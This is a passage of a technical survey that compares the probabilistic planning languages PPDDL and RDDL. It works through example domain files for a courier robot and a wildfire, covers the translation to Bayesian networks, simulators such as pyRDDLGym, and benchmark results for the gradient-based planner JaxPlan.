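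Continuous quantities also make planning difficult. If an observation is an exact distance reading, no two simulations receive the same one, so each opens a new branch and the tree never gets deep. POMCPOW, a 2018 extension of POMCP, limits branching by adding new branches to a node only as its visits increase. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) still describes continuous states, actions and observations as a formidable challenge, as well as state spaces that grow when a robot discovers new objects.

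Planners also need a model to simulate. *VOiLA* (2026) learns one with diffusion models. It allows continuous states and observations but only a finite set of actions. It also notes that almost all approximate solvers that scale to large problems start from a given initial belief. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds explicit belief tracking to language models, treats learning the belief model from data as a separate line of research.

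## PPDDL: actions with probabilistic effects

Every planner described so far needs a model of the world as input. For large problems, researchers write that model in a planning language, and a program expands it into states, actions and probabilities. The usual language for problems without chance is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). In *PDDL the planning domain definition language*, Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) hoped that it would encourage researchers to test their planners on standard problems written in comparable notations. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) still calls it the de facto standard. Its main advantage is that users can change planners without changing the model, because any compliant planner can read the same files.

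A PDDL description consists of a domain file and a problem file. The domain file lists predicates, which can be true or false of objects, and action schemas, which are general descriptions of actions. Each schema has parameters, a precondition that must hold for the action to be possible, and an effect. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

Younes and Littman (2004) introduced PPDDL1.0, which added probabilistic effects and rewards to PDDL, for that year's International Planning Competition, the first with a probabilistic track. They started from a 2003 version of PDDL and left out actions with durations so that entrants could concentrate on uncertainty.

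### The bomb and the toilet

The main addition is the effect `(probabilistic p1 e1 … pk ek)`, in which each effect ei happens with probability pi. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, nothing changes in the remaining cases.

Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, illustrate probabilistic effects with a puzzle called "Bomb and Toilet". One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet defuses the bomb. Each dunk also clogs the toilet with probability 0.05. The goal is to defuse the bomb and leave the toilet unclogged.

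The domain file has three predicates: `(bomb-in-package ?pkg)`, `(toilet-clogged)` and `(bomb-defused)`. The question mark shows that `?pkg` is an object variable. The only action schema, `dunk-package`, takes the parameter `?pkg` and has no precondition, so the agent can dunk either package at any time. Its effect has two parts joined by `and`. The conditional effect `(when (bomb-in-package ?pkg) (bomb-defused))` defuses the bomb if the package contains it, and the probabilistic effect `(probabilistic 0.05 (toilet-clogged))` clogs the toilet with probability 0.05.

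The problem file declares two objects, `package1` and `package2`, so grounding gives two actions and four Boolean variables. The initial state uses a probabilistic effect to put the bomb in `package1` or `package2`, with probability 0.5 each. The other two variables start false because the file doesn't list them. The goal requires `(bomb-defused)` and `(not (toilet-clogged))`.

This file has no rewards, so the objective is to maximize the probability of reaching the goal. The best policy dunks the package that contains the bomb and succeeds with probability 0.95. If the toilet clogs, no action can clear it, so the goal cannot be reached.

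### Rewards, goals and metrics

PPDDL reserves a numeric fluent called `reward` for the total reward so far. Effects can increase or decrease it, but no precondition or condition may refer to it. Without that rule, the total would have to be part of the state, and a courier at Midway with a total of −10 would be in a different state from one at Midway with −20.

In a domain with rewards, the default objective is to maximize expected reward. The goal then only marks the states where execution ends, and `:goal-reward` gives a one-time reward for entering them. A `:metric` line sets the objective explicitly. For example, `(:metric maximize (goal-achieved))` makes the probability of reaching the goal the objective, even if the file contains rewards.

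Littman and Younes (2003), in *IPC-4 Probabilistic Planning Track*, a list of answers for competitors, call the contrast between goals and rewards largely false. The probability of reaching a goal equals the expected reward if reaching it earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A reward problem can also be turned into a goal problem by giving each transition a chance of jumping to the goal, in proportion to its reward, and a chance of jumping to a dead end, in proportion to how far the reward falls short of the maximum. They left open whether a planner that worked this way would be competitive.

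### The courier in PPDDL

The courier problem from the first section, in which the robot always knows its state, can be written as follows.

```
(define (domain courier)
  (:requirements :negative-preconditions :mdp)
  (:predicates (midway) (delivered) (lost))

  (:action short
    :precondition (and (not (midway)) (not (lost)))
    :effect (probabilistic
              0.8 (delivered)
              0.2 (and (lost) (decrease (reward) 100))))

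  (:action long
    :precondition (and (not (midway)) (not (lost)))
    :effect (and (midway) (decrease (reward) 10)))

  (:action go
    :precondition (midway)
    :effect (probabilistic
              0.9 (and (delivered) (not (midway))))))

(define (problem one-parcel)
  (:domain courier)
  (:init)
  (:goal (delivered))
  (:goal-reward 50)
  (:metric maximize (reward)))
```

The `:requirements` line lists the optional language features the file uses. `:mdp` covers both probabilistic effects and rewards, and `:negative-preconditions` permits `not` in preconditions. The predicates have no parameters because there is only one robot and one parcel. All three are false at Start, so the `:init` line is empty.

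The preconditions of `short` and `long` rule out Midway and Lost. They needn't rule out Delivered, because no action applies in a goal state. The effect of `short` lists both outcomes. `long` is deterministic, so its effect is a plain `and`. `go` lists only the successful outcome, so in the remaining 10% of cases the robot stays at Midway.

A fact stays true until some effect makes it false, so `go` must include `(not (midway))`. Otherwise the final state would have the parcel delivered and the robot still at Midway. In Lost, no action's precondition holds, so the robot can do nothing more.

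In the problem file, `:goal-reward` gives the reward of 50 for delivery by either route. The `:metric` line repeats the default for a domain with rewards and could be left out.

### From the file to an MDP

Younes and colleagues define the meaning of a PPDDL problem as an MDP whose state variables are the grounded predicates and whose actions are the grounded action schemas. A program computes an action's expected reward from its effect. It adds rewards joined by `and`, weights chance outcomes by their probabilities, and counts a `when` effect only if its condition holds. For `short` at Start this gives 0.2 × (−100) = −20. The goal reward adds 0.8 × 50 = 40, for a total of 20, as in the first section.

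To get the transition probabilities, the program builds a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) for each action, one kind of effect at a time:

- With an empty effect, every variable keeps its value.
- A simple effect such as `(delivered)` fixes the variable's next value, whatever its present one.
- A `when` effect adds arrows from the variables in its condition to the variables it may change. If the condition is false, they keep their values.
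- With effects joined by `and`, each variable takes its next value from the part that changes it.
- A `probabilistic` effect adds an auxiliary variable with one value for each outcome, and its value determines which outcome's tables apply.

The effect of `go` has two outcomes, so its auxiliary variable has two values.

| Auxiliary variable | Probability | Next *delivered* | Next *midway* | Next *lost* |
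|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | true | false | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

One random draw determines both *delivered* and *midway*, so the robot can't deliver the parcel and also stay at Midway. The DBN in the first section did this with an arrow from *delivered* to *midway*. No later step depends on the auxiliary variable, so it doesn't enlarge the state. Summing over its values gives the original transition probabilities from Midway, 0.9 to Delivered and 0.1 to Midway.

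The paper's rule for `and` has a mistake. For each variable, it finds the probability of being true after each part alone, and takes the largest. If *midway* is true before a delivery, the effect `(delivered)` leaves it true with probability 1, so the rule keeps *midway* true despite `(not (midway))`. Taking the probability from the part that changes the variable avoids this.

Chance effects can also contain other effects. In the paper's coffee-delivery example, a robot in the office hands over the coffee with probability 0.8. If it fails to, it loses the coffee half the time. The action has three chance effects in all, so its DBN has three auxiliary variables in addition to the current and next values of six state variables.

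An earlier paper by Younes and Littman defines the same MDP without a DBN. It rewrites each effect as a single list of deterministic outcomes with their probabilities. This list can be very long. If each of 20 shops opens with probability 0.5 while the robot travels, the PPDDL file needs only 20 short probabilistic effects, but the list has 2²⁰, or about a million, outcomes. The DBN needs only 20 auxiliary variables with two values each.

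The two papers also define rewards differently. The earlier one attaches the reward to the transition, so every outcome that leads to the same next state must bring the same reward. If the customer tips the courier half the time, both cases lead from Midway to Delivered with different rewards, so the file is invalid under the earlier definition. The later one uses only the expected reward of the action and would count half the tip. This doesn't change which policy is best for a planner that maximizes expected reward.

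### Equivalence with DBNs, and the saving from schemas

A DBN can also be translated into PPDDL. Each row of its tables becomes a conditional probabilistic effect, such as `(when (midway) (probabilistic 0.9 (delivered)))`. If one variable's next value depends on another's, the file puts both changes in the same outcome. Littman and Younes reassured researchers who preferred DBNs that this translation was possible, but thought that doing it efficiently was a research topic in itself.

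In the other direction, any PPDDL action can be rewritten, with at most a polynomial increase in size, in an older notation that Littman related to DBNs in 1997. Younes and colleagues conclude that grounded PPDDL and DBNs are equivalent as representations.

The equivalence applies after grounding, which increases the size of the problem. With n schemas of c parameters each and m objects, there are up to n × mᶜ grounded actions. (The paper prints the formula with m and n exchanged.) For example, with 10 robots, 100 parcels and 50 places, the schema "robot r carries parcel p from place a to place b" produces 10 × 100 × 50 × 50 = 2.5 million actions, and the predicate "parcel p is at place a" produces 5,000 variables. Adding one parcel takes a line or two in the problem file and adds 25,000 actions.

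A planner could work on the schemas directly and avoid the growth, but Younes and colleagues expected most entrants in 2004 to ground the problems first, and most did. When a planner does this, the short file saves work for the person who writes it, but the planner still has to handle the large problem.

### What PPDDL leaves out

A PPDDL file can't specify a discount factor or a horizon. The 2004 competition therefore used undiscounted total reward, and the organisers had to design problems in which that total stayed bounded. Every action gave a negative reward, only reaching the goal gave a positive one, and planners could stop at any time with a "done" action.

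With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the courier should take the short route, but no line in the file can express that. The modeller has to build the discount into the actions instead, replacing a factor of 0.9 with a 10% chance, after each step, that the customer cancels. With a new predicate `(cancelled)`, two of the actions become:

```
(:action long
  :precondition (and (not (midway)) (not (lost))
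                     (not (cancelled)))
  :effect (and (decrease (reward) 10)
               (probabilistic 0.9 (midway)
                              0.1 (cancelled))))

(:action go
  :precondition (midway)
  :effect (probabilistic
            0.9  (and (delivered) (not (midway)))
            0.01 (and (cancelled) (not (midway)))))
```

The failed 10% of `go` is now split into a 1% chance that the customer cancels and a 9% chance that the robot tries again. `short` needs only the extra precondition, because it always ends the episode. Without discounting, the values in this file are 49.45 at Midway and 34.51 at Start, the same as the discounted values in the original. To change the discount factor, though, the modeller has to recalculate the probabilities in every action that doesn't end the episode.

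A cancellation is an exogenous event. PPDDL's grammar has no construct for such events, so every action during which one might happen must include it. *Extending PDDL to model stochastic decision processes* (Younes, 2003) had proposed an `:event` construct, which works like an action but is beyond the agent's control. One cancellation event would then have covered every action, but PPDDL1.0 did not include the construct. Younes described events as a modelling convenience that added no expressive power. The courier file supports this, since it describes the cancellations correctly without events, though it has to repeat them across actions.

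Sanner (2018), in *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, objects that PPDDL allows only one independent event to affect a fluent. By the published definition, this is true only when the events conflict, so two chance effects may both make the same fact true. But suppose that in one step the sun comes out with probability 0.2 and a cloud covers it with probability 0.2. If the modeller joins these effects with `and`, *sunlit* becomes both true and false 4% of the time, which makes the action invalid. The modeller has to decide what happens in that case and write the combined outcomes by hand.

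Probabilities in PPDDL must be plain numbers. In Sanner's wildfire example, the chance that a patch of land catches fire rises with the number of burning neighbours, from about 0.01 with none to 0.97 with eight. A PPDDL file needs a separate conditional effect for each number of burning neighbours, whereas RDDL can calculate the probability with one formula.

*Observations.* PPDDL has no observation probabilities, so it describes MDPs and not POMDPs. A probabilistic effect in `:init` doesn't hide the initial state, because the competition's server drew that state and sent it to the planner before the first action. Littman and Younes included random initial states only because they were convenient to write. In "Bomb and Toilet", the planner therefore sees which package holds the bomb and can succeed with probability 0.95. In the usual version of the puzzle, the agent doesn't know which package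 holds the bomb. If it had to dunk both, it would succeed with probability 0.95², or 0.90.

The difference is larger for the courier in the glass corridor. A PPDDL file can make the corridor sunlit with probability 0.3333 (PPDDL numbers are decimals, so 1/3 has to be rounded) and make the success of `short` depend on the light. The courier would know the light from the start and would take the short route whenever the corridor was clear. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected value is 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 34.5 = 44.8, compared with 36.2 for a courier that has to look first. A "look" action in the PPDDL file would never be worth taking.

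PPDDL allows an agent one action at each step, so letting several robots move at once requires a separate joint action for every combination of moves. Ten couriers that each choose between two routes have 1,024 combinations, and Sanner counts 3⁶ = 729 for six lifts that can each go up, go down or stay. The robots can take turns instead, but this distorts time. If each turn counts as a step and the discount factor is 0.9, the tenth robot's reward falls to 39% of its value only because that robot moves last.

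PPDDL1.0 has no derived predicates, which are facts that follow from other facts by a rule. PDDL gained them in 2004, but PPDDL1.0 extends the earlier version, and its grammar lets a domain define only actions. With a derived predicate, the courier file could define "at Start" once, as not at Midway, not delivered and not lost, and both routes could use it. The omission matters more for a fact such as "place b is reachable from place a by open streets". Without a rule to define it, every action that opens or closes a street must update the fact for every pair of places.

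### Variants and tools in 2025 and 2026

The competition has moved to RDDL, but researchers still use PPDDL as an input language for planners and as a base for variants. Probabilistic Fast Downward adds probabilistic effects to the classical planner Fast Downward. The documentation in Saarland University's *AI 24/25 Project Software* describes a version that takes PPDDL files and maximizes rewards or minimizes costs. *Software*, a list of one researcher's tools, lists LAO\* and LRTDP among the planner's algorithms and also includes a set of PPDDL benchmarks. *MDPSim*, the simulator written for the 2004 competition, is still available under an open-source licence.

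The newest of the tools is Plado, a Python library that reads PPDDL and adds derived predicates. The package index piwheels' *plado* (2024) lists its first release in October 2024 and its latest in October 2025. Plado is part of the toolkit for the Beluga AI Challenge, which Airbus designed around an assembly and transport scheduling problem. According to AI-on-Demand Platform's *Recognizing Excellence in the Beluga™ AI Challenge* (2026), one two-person team won both the deterministic and the probabilistic scalability tracks. The team used language models to write strategies for the problem as code, rather than relying on a general planner.

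Support for probabilistic effects is patchy elsewhere. The parser in Loki, a PDDL library, accepts them, but the component that translates problems for planners does not, according to the library's PyPI page.

Berman, Brafman and Karpas (2025), in *Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions*, extend a variant of PPDDL to actions that take time and overlap. They split each action into a start and an end, record which actions are in progress, and constrain the time between the start and the end. This only doubles the number of actions, whereas an earlier approach treated every compatible set of actions as one joint action, so the number of actions could grow exponentially. Their planner, which builds on Monte Carlo tree search, chooses when to start an action as well as which one. A safe action that often fails but can be repeated is usually better than a quick one that risks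 a dead end, but it may be worse if a deadline leaves no time for repeats. Actions with contradictory possible effects can't overlap.

Other systems borrow only PPDDL's way of writing effects. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn a plain-English description into rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. A person checks the rules, a program expands them into an MDP, and a model checker computes the policy. Saccon and colleagues chose this approach because they consider PPDDL and RDDL too limited to capture real robotic environments. In their notation, an effect may leave an object unspecified, such as "the robot now holds some block". The program then creates one next state for each possible block and divides the probability equally among them. In PPDDL, the modeller would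 have to list the blocks and their probabilities in the action, and change the list whenever the number of blocks changed.

Learning methods can also output their models in PPDDL. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a method that queries a black-box agent and learns a probabilistic model of what it can do. The method writes the model in PPDDL using concepts the agent's users already know, so that they can read it. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues continue this research in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (2025).

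## RDDL: a rule of change for every variable

A PPDDL file describes actions and lists the facts that each one changes. An RDDL file instead lists the variables and gives each one a formula for its next value, which can depend on the agent's actions. Scott Sanner set out the language in an unpublished manuscript in 2010. *Introduction to MDP Modeling and Interaction via RDDL and pyRDDLGym* (Sanner and Taitler, 2024) describes the change from PPDDL to RDDL as a move from an action-centric language to a fluent-centric one.

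RDDL grew out of traffic control, where several lights change at once while cars move, brake and change lanes independently. Sanner (2012), in *Discrete and Continuous Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, gives simultaneous actions and independent exogenous events as the main reason for leaving PPDDL. Sanner thought PPDDL could have been extended with observations, random continuous quantities and richer rewards. Simultaneous chance effects were harder to add because some may contradict one another.

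In a building with lifts, a lift may pick up everyone waiting on a floor in the same step that a new person arrives there. In PPDDL, these two effects on the fact "someone is waiting" would contradict each other. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description* instead gives a single formula for the fact. If someone is waiting and no lift going up has its doors open on that floor, the fact stays true. Otherwise, it becomes true with that floor's arrival probability, so someone can be waiting again in the same step that a lift empties the floor. No contradiction is possible, because each variable has only one formula.

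### A domain file, block by block

A RDDL problem has a domain file for the general rules and an instance file for the details of one case. A standard teaching example is a wildfire that spreads between the cells of a map. The version below is adapted from *Fighting Wildfires*, by Shalaby, Zhou and colleagues, and represents each cell as one object instead of a pair of coordinates.

```
domain wildfire {
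  types { cell : object; };

  pvariables {
    NEIGHBOR(cell, cell) : { non-fluent, bool, default = false };
    TARGET(cell)         : { non-fluent, bool, default = false };
    burning(cell)        : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    out-of-fuel(cell)    : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    put-out(cell)        : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
    cut-out(cell)        : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
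  };

  cpfs {
    burning'(?c) =
      if (put-out(?c) | out-of-fuel(?c)) then false
      else if (burning(?c)) then true
      else if (TARGET(?c) ^ ~(exists_{?d : cell}
               [NEIGHBOR(?c, ?d) ^ burning(?d)])) then false
      else Bernoulli(1.0 / (1.0 + exp[4.5 - (sum_{?d : cell}
               [NEIGHBOR(?c, ?d) ^ burning(?d)])]));

    out-of-fuel'(?c) =
      out-of-fuel(?c) | burning(?c) | (cut-out(?c) ^ ~TARGET(?c));
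  };

  reward = -(sum_{?c : cell} [
      10*put-out(?c) + 5*cut-out(?c)
      + 100*(TARGET(?c) ^ (burning(?c) | out-of-fuel(?c)))
      + 5*(~TARGET(?c) ^ burning(?c)) ]);

  action-preconditions {
    forall_{?c : cell} [put-out(?c) => burning(?c)];
    forall_{?c : cell} [cut-out(?c) => ~out-of-fuel(?c)];
  };
}
```

The `types` block declares the classes of objects. A type can also be a fixed list of values, such as the four places where the courier may be. The `pvariables` block declares the variables, which RDDL calls fluents even when they never change. There are five kinds:

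- A non-fluent is a constant, such as which cells are neighbours.
- A state-fluent is part of the state.
- An action-fluent is a variable that the agent sets at each step. Leaving it at its default value means not taking that action.
- An interm-fluent (intermediate fluent) holds a value that the simulator computes during a step and then discards.
- An observ-fluent (observation fluent) is a signal that the agent receives in a POMDP.

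The `cpfs` block holds the conditional probability functions, one for each state-fluent, intermediate fluent and observation fluent. An apostrophe marks a variable's next value, and `?c` stands for any cell. `^`, `|` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not". `Bernoulli(p)` is randomly true with probability p. Because true counts as 1 and false as 0 in arithmetic, the sum in the formula for `burning'` counts the burning neighbours. One burning neighbour raises an ordinary cell's chance of catching fire from 1.1% to 2.9%, and three raise it to 18%. A target, such as a school, can catch fire only from a neighbour.

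The formulas here read only current values, so putting out a fire doesn't stop it from igniting its neighbours during the same step. Unlike in PPDDL, the modeller also has to write down what stays the same, as in `else if (burning(?c)) then true`.

The reward is a formula too. Here it subtracts an amount for each action and each burning cell, and 100 at every later step for each target that has burnt out. Action preconditions can restrict combinations of actions as well as single ones, for example to stop two traffic lights from being green together. An optional `state-invariants` block lists conditions that every valid state must meet, such as each lift being on exactly one floor. The other optional block, `termination`, lists conditions that end an episode. The developers of pyRDDLGym added it because the original language had only fixed-length problems.

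Once the program has grounded the file, the formulas form a dynamic Bayesian network with an extra node for the reward. The language's name refers to this with the term "influence diagram", which means a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and rewards.

In the instance file, the `non-fluents` block lists the objects and any constants that differ from their defaults, and the `instance` block gives the initial state, the number of steps, the discount factor and the number of actions the agent may take at once. The tutorial's instance is a three-by-three grid with three targets and a fire in one corner. It needs 40 lines to state which cells are neighbours. A ten-by-ten grid would need 684 such lines and have 2²⁰⁰ states, but the domain file would stay the same.

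### Many changes at once

In the first step of the small wildfire instance, seven of the eight other cells can each catch fire independently. The eighth is a target with no burning neighbour. Whatever the agent does, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible next states.

In PPDDL, the modeller would have to repeat the rules for how the fire spreads in `put-out`, in `cut-out` and in a third action for doing nothing. With a conditional effect for each cell and each number of burning neighbours, a ten-by-ten grid grounds to 201 actions with up to 900 conditional effects each, or about 180,000 in all. The RDDL file grounds to 200 formulas for the same grid.

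A patient modeller could still write that PPDDL file, since no cell in a grid has more than eight neighbours. On a map of arbitrary shape, a cell may have any number of neighbours, so no fixed list of conditional effects would cover every map. The RDDL formula works for all of them because it uses a count. When ICAPS (2011), the planning conference that hosts the competition, switched languages, it called RDDL strictly more expressive than PPDDL for general descriptions and equally expressive after grounding. Planners that read PPDDL could therefore still enter, using translated files that were already grounded.

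The difference between PPDDL and RDDL is greater when actions can be simultaneous. If the fire service can treat five cells at once, the RDDL modeller changes `max-nondef-actions` in the instance from 1 to 5. In PPDDL, the number of joint actions for a ten-by-ten grid would grow to about 2.5 billion. *Transfer of Deep Reactive Policies for MDP Planning* (2018) gives this exponential growth as the reason Action-Schema Nets, neural networks that learn policies for PPDDL problems, could not scale to its RDDL problems.

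### The courier and the hidden sunlight

RDDL can also describe the courier in the glass corridor, which PPDDL cannot. The robot doesn't know whether the corridor is sunlit, and when it looks, the report it gets is right 90% of the time.

```
domain hidden_courier {
  requirements { partially-observed, multivalued, intermediate-nodes };

  types { spot : {@start, @midway, @delivered, @lost}; };

  pvariables {
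    ACCURACY   : { non-fluent, real, default = 0.9 };
    ready      : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    sunlit     : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    place      : { state-fluent, spot, default = @start };
    look       : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
    take-short : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
    take-long  : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
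    go         : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
    arrives    : { interm-fluent, bool };
    see-place  : { observ-fluent, spot };
    see-sun    : { observ-fluent, bool };
  };

  cpfs {
    ready'  = true;
    sunlit' = if (ready) then sunlit else Bernoulli(1.0 / 3.0);

    arrives = if (take-short ^ sunlit) then Bernoulli(0.4)
              else if (take-short) then true
              else if (go) then Bernoulli(0.9)
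              else false;

    place'  = if (arrives) then @delivered
              else if (take-short) then @lost
              else if (take-long) then @midway
              else place;

    see-place = place';
    see-sun = if (~look) then false
              else if (sunlit') then Bernoulli(ACCURACY)
              else Bernoulli(1.0 - ACCURACY);
  };

  reward = 50*arrives - 100*(take-short ^ ~arrives)
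           - 10*take-long - look;

  action-preconditions {
    (look | take-short | take-long) => (ready ^ (place == @start));
    go => (place == @midway);
  };

  termination { place == @delivered; place == @lost; };
}

non-fluents courier_constants {
  domain = hidden_courier;
  non-fluents { ACCURACY = 0.9; };
}

instance one_parcel {
  domain = hidden_courier;
  non-fluents = courier_constants;
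  init-state { place = @start; };
  max-nondef-actions = 1;
  horizon = 41;
  discount = 0.9;
}
```

The uncertain start needs a workaround because the `init-state` block gives each variable a single value, so it can't express "sunlit with probability 1/3". Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2022) explain in *pyRDDLGym* that resetting an environment always returns it to the same initial state, so simulation doesn't randomize the start either. If the block set `sunlit` to true or false, any planner that read the file would know its value, and looking would be pointless, as in the PPDDL version.

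The file therefore adds a set-up step. During this step `ready` is false, so the preconditions rule out every action and the robot can only wait, while the formula for `sunlit'` draws the light's value at random. From then on `ready` is true and the light keeps its value. The robot has received no report, so its belief in sunlight is 1/3, as the problem requires.

The set-up step takes one time step, so the horizon is 41 instead of 40. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra step reduces the value of the best plan from 36.2 to 32.6. The values of all other plans shrink by the same proportion, so the robot should still look first.

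The intermediate fluent `arrives` represents a single random draw that both the place and the reward depend on. If each formula made its own draw, the robot could lose the parcel and still earn the 50 for delivering it. PPDDL's `probabilistic` effect avoids this problem without an extra variable. *Fighting Wildfires* warns that few planners can handle intermediate fluents, and Sanner noted in 2018 that PROST could not.

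The robot always recognises its place, but Taitler and colleagues point out that RDDL has no way to mark a state variable as visible, so the file has to define a second variable, `see-place`, that copies the robot's place. They also advise modellers not to rely on preconditions alone. They say that, by default, pyRDDLGym warns about an illegal action, substitutes a default value and carries on. Strict enforcement is safer for this file, because the formula for `arrives` doesn't check where the robot is when it chooses `go`.

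### The two languages compared

| | PPDDL | RDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of description | An action and its effects | A variable and its next value |
| Facts that nothing changes | Persist automatically | Persist only if the formula keeps them |
| Simultaneous actions | One joint action per combination | A limit in the instance file |
| Exogenous events | Repeated in every action | Part of the affected variable's formula |
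| Results that depend on one draw | One outcome with several changes | An intermediate fluent |
| Probabilities | Plain numbers | Formulas |
| Continuous variables | Numeric fluents, but no continuous distributions | Real-valued states, actions and observations, with normal and other distributions |
| Observations | None | Observation fluents |
| Uncertain initial state | A random draw that the planner then sees | A set-up step |
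| Discounting | Built into each action by hand | One line in the instance file |
| Horizon | None | A fixed number of steps |
| Goals | A goal condition | Reward, plus a termination condition in pyRDDLGym |

A Mars rover example in Sanner's tutorials illustrates continuous variables. The rover's next position is its current position plus the distance it chooses to move, plus normally distributed noise whose variance grows with that distance. The example contains a mistake that the language allows. The variance is a constant times the move, so it is negative when the rover moves left. The formula needs the absolute value of the move.

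Sanner didn't regard the fluent-centred style as better in every way. The 2012 tutorial lists a return to describing effects, which is easier to write, as a possible extension. The open question was how to resolve conflicts between simultaneous effects, the problem that had led to RDDL. *Fighting Wildfires* also notes that PPDDL is more compact for Triangle Tireworld, a standard domain.

### What RDDL costs

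A short RDDL file can describe a very large grounded model. In the wildfire file, a 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 cells, so the table for `NEIGHBOR` has 100 million entries, one for each pair of cells. A simulator that evaluates the formula as written adds up 100 million terms at every step, almost all of them zero.

In RDDL, a modeller has to express a goal as a reward. To maximize the courier's chance of delivery, the modeller would write `reward = arrives` and set the discount to 1. Because the horizon is finite, this maximizes the chance of delivery within a fixed number of steps. If the last stretch succeeded once in 10,000 tries, the chance of delivery within 40 steps would be about 0.4%, although the parcel would arrive eventually. RDDL2, a later dialect by Sanner and Thomas Keller, added goal problems with no fixed horizon. Dialects also cause compatibility problems. The 2018 competition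 used language features that pyRDDLGym did not support, so later comparisons of planners have had to leave out its problems.

RDDL also forbids cyclic definitions. A simulator has to compute the variables in some order, so no variable's value may depend on itself within a step. This excludes natural rules such as "a place is reachable if an open street connects it to a reachable place". The modeller can define one intermediate fluent for places one street away, another for two streets, and so on, but a town where some place is 30 streets away needs 30 such fluents. Alternatively, the model can extend reachability by one street per time step, and the values then take 30 steps to become correct.

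Brafman, Tolpin and Wertheim (2023), in *Probabilistic Programs as an Action Description Language*, object that an RDDL formula can assign each variable only once. In their example, a swarm of locusts moves twice a night, and each move depends on how many plants remain nearby. The RDDL file needs nine intermediate fluents, and a third move would add five more. A probabilistic program (ordinary code that can also make random draws) handles the moves with a loop, so adding a third means changing a 2 to a 3. They compare tested RDDL with pseudocode, so the comparison shows the difference in length better than the difference in effort.

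Their second example is a robot that tidies a children's room and keeps finding more toys. A RDDL instance lists all its objects beforehand, so it can't describe a world with no maximum number of toys. A modeller could include 100 possible toys and a variable for whether each has turned up, but would have to guess the limit.

Sanner and Taitler defend the restrictions by arguing that a planner can only run an arbitrary program, but can translate RDDL's formulas into other forms, such as decision diagrams, optimization problems and code that computes gradients.

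### Simulators

Sanner's original tool, rddlsim, is a Java program that parses and simulates RDDL files. It also translates problems with only Boolean variables into grounded PPDDL and the formats of the planners SPUDD and Symbolic Perseus. A planner connects to it over a network, which suits a competition but makes quick experiments awkward. Its developers now direct users who don't need Java to pyRDDLGym.

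Taitler and colleagues built pyRDDLGym to turn RDDL files into environments for Gym, the interface that most reinforcement learning software used. An agent resets the environment, sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. At each step, pyRDDLGym checks the action, computes the formulas in dependency order, and tests the new state against the invariants and termination conditions. The original language required modellers to number the layers of intermediate fluents, but pyRDDLGym works out the order itself. PDDLGym, an earlier and similar tool, simulates some of PPDDL's chance effects but not observations or simultaneous actions.

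The current pyRDDLGym documentation lists several planners that work with the toolkit besides PROST, including standard reinforcement learning algorithms, exact symbolic dynamic programming and JaxPlan, which uses gradients.

### Planning with gradients

JAX is a library that compiles numerical programs and computes their derivatives automatically. JaxPlan translates a RDDL file into a JAX program that takes a sequence of actions and returns the total reward. The derivative of that reward shows how a small change in each action would affect the total. The planner repeatedly adjusts all the actions in the direction that increases the reward. In replanning mode, it carries out only the first action and then plans again, as UCT does.

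This requires smooth formulas, and RDDL's logic is not smooth. *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024) describes the replacements. Truth values become numbers between 0 and 1, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "if c then a else b" becomes c × a + (1 − c) × b. An action also becomes a number, which the planner rounds to 0 or 1 at the end. Suppose the courier can see its state again, has two steps left, and takes the short route "to degree u". The short route is worth 20 and the long one 30.5 after discounting, so the smoothed value is 20u + 30.5(1 − u), or 30.5 − 10.5u. The derivative is −10.5, so the planner lowers u until the courier takes the long route.

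Comparisons are harder to smooth. JaxPlan replaces "a > b" with an S-shaped curve in (a − b)τ, and a larger τ makes the curve steeper. Suppose a generator switches on at a power of 1 and the plan sets it to 0.5. With τ = 100, the derivative there is practically zero, so the planner gets almost no gradient toward more power. With τ = 2, the derivative is about 0.4, but a generator that is off counts as 27% on in the model.

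A fixed sequence of actions also can't use a report. In the hidden-sunlight problem, looking and then taking the long route is worth 30.1, less than the 34.5 for taking the long route at once. A planner that considers only fixed sequences would therefore never look, even if it replanned after every step.

Gimelfarb and colleagues compared JaxPlan with two kinds of rival on 155 instances of 19 domains. GurobiPlan is their own planner, which replaces random quantities with their averages and passes the result to a commercial optimizer. The others are past competition winners: PROST for discrete problems and DiSProD, another gradient-based planner, for problems with continuous variables. A score of 0 means no better than acting at random or doing nothing, and 1 is the best result among the planners compared. These are some of the averages with five seconds per decision:

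| Domain | JaxPlan | GurobiPlan | Past winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.64 (PROST) |
| SysAdmin (keeping a computer network running) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.92 (PROST) |
| Academic Advising | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.38 (PROST) |
| Triangle Tireworld | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.99 (PROST) |
| HVAC (heating a building) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 (DiSProD) |
| PowerGen (running power stations) | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.92 (DiSProD) |
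| Mars Rover | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.24 (DiSProD) |

JaxPlan did best on problems where many independent events happen at once and a bad action can be corrected later. It did badly on problems with dead ends or long chains of prerequisites. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that its random samples may miss an unlikely route into a dead end. The comparison favoured the two new planners, because the researchers tuned the settings of those two for each instance, for up to ten hours, while PROST and DiSProD kept their competition settings.

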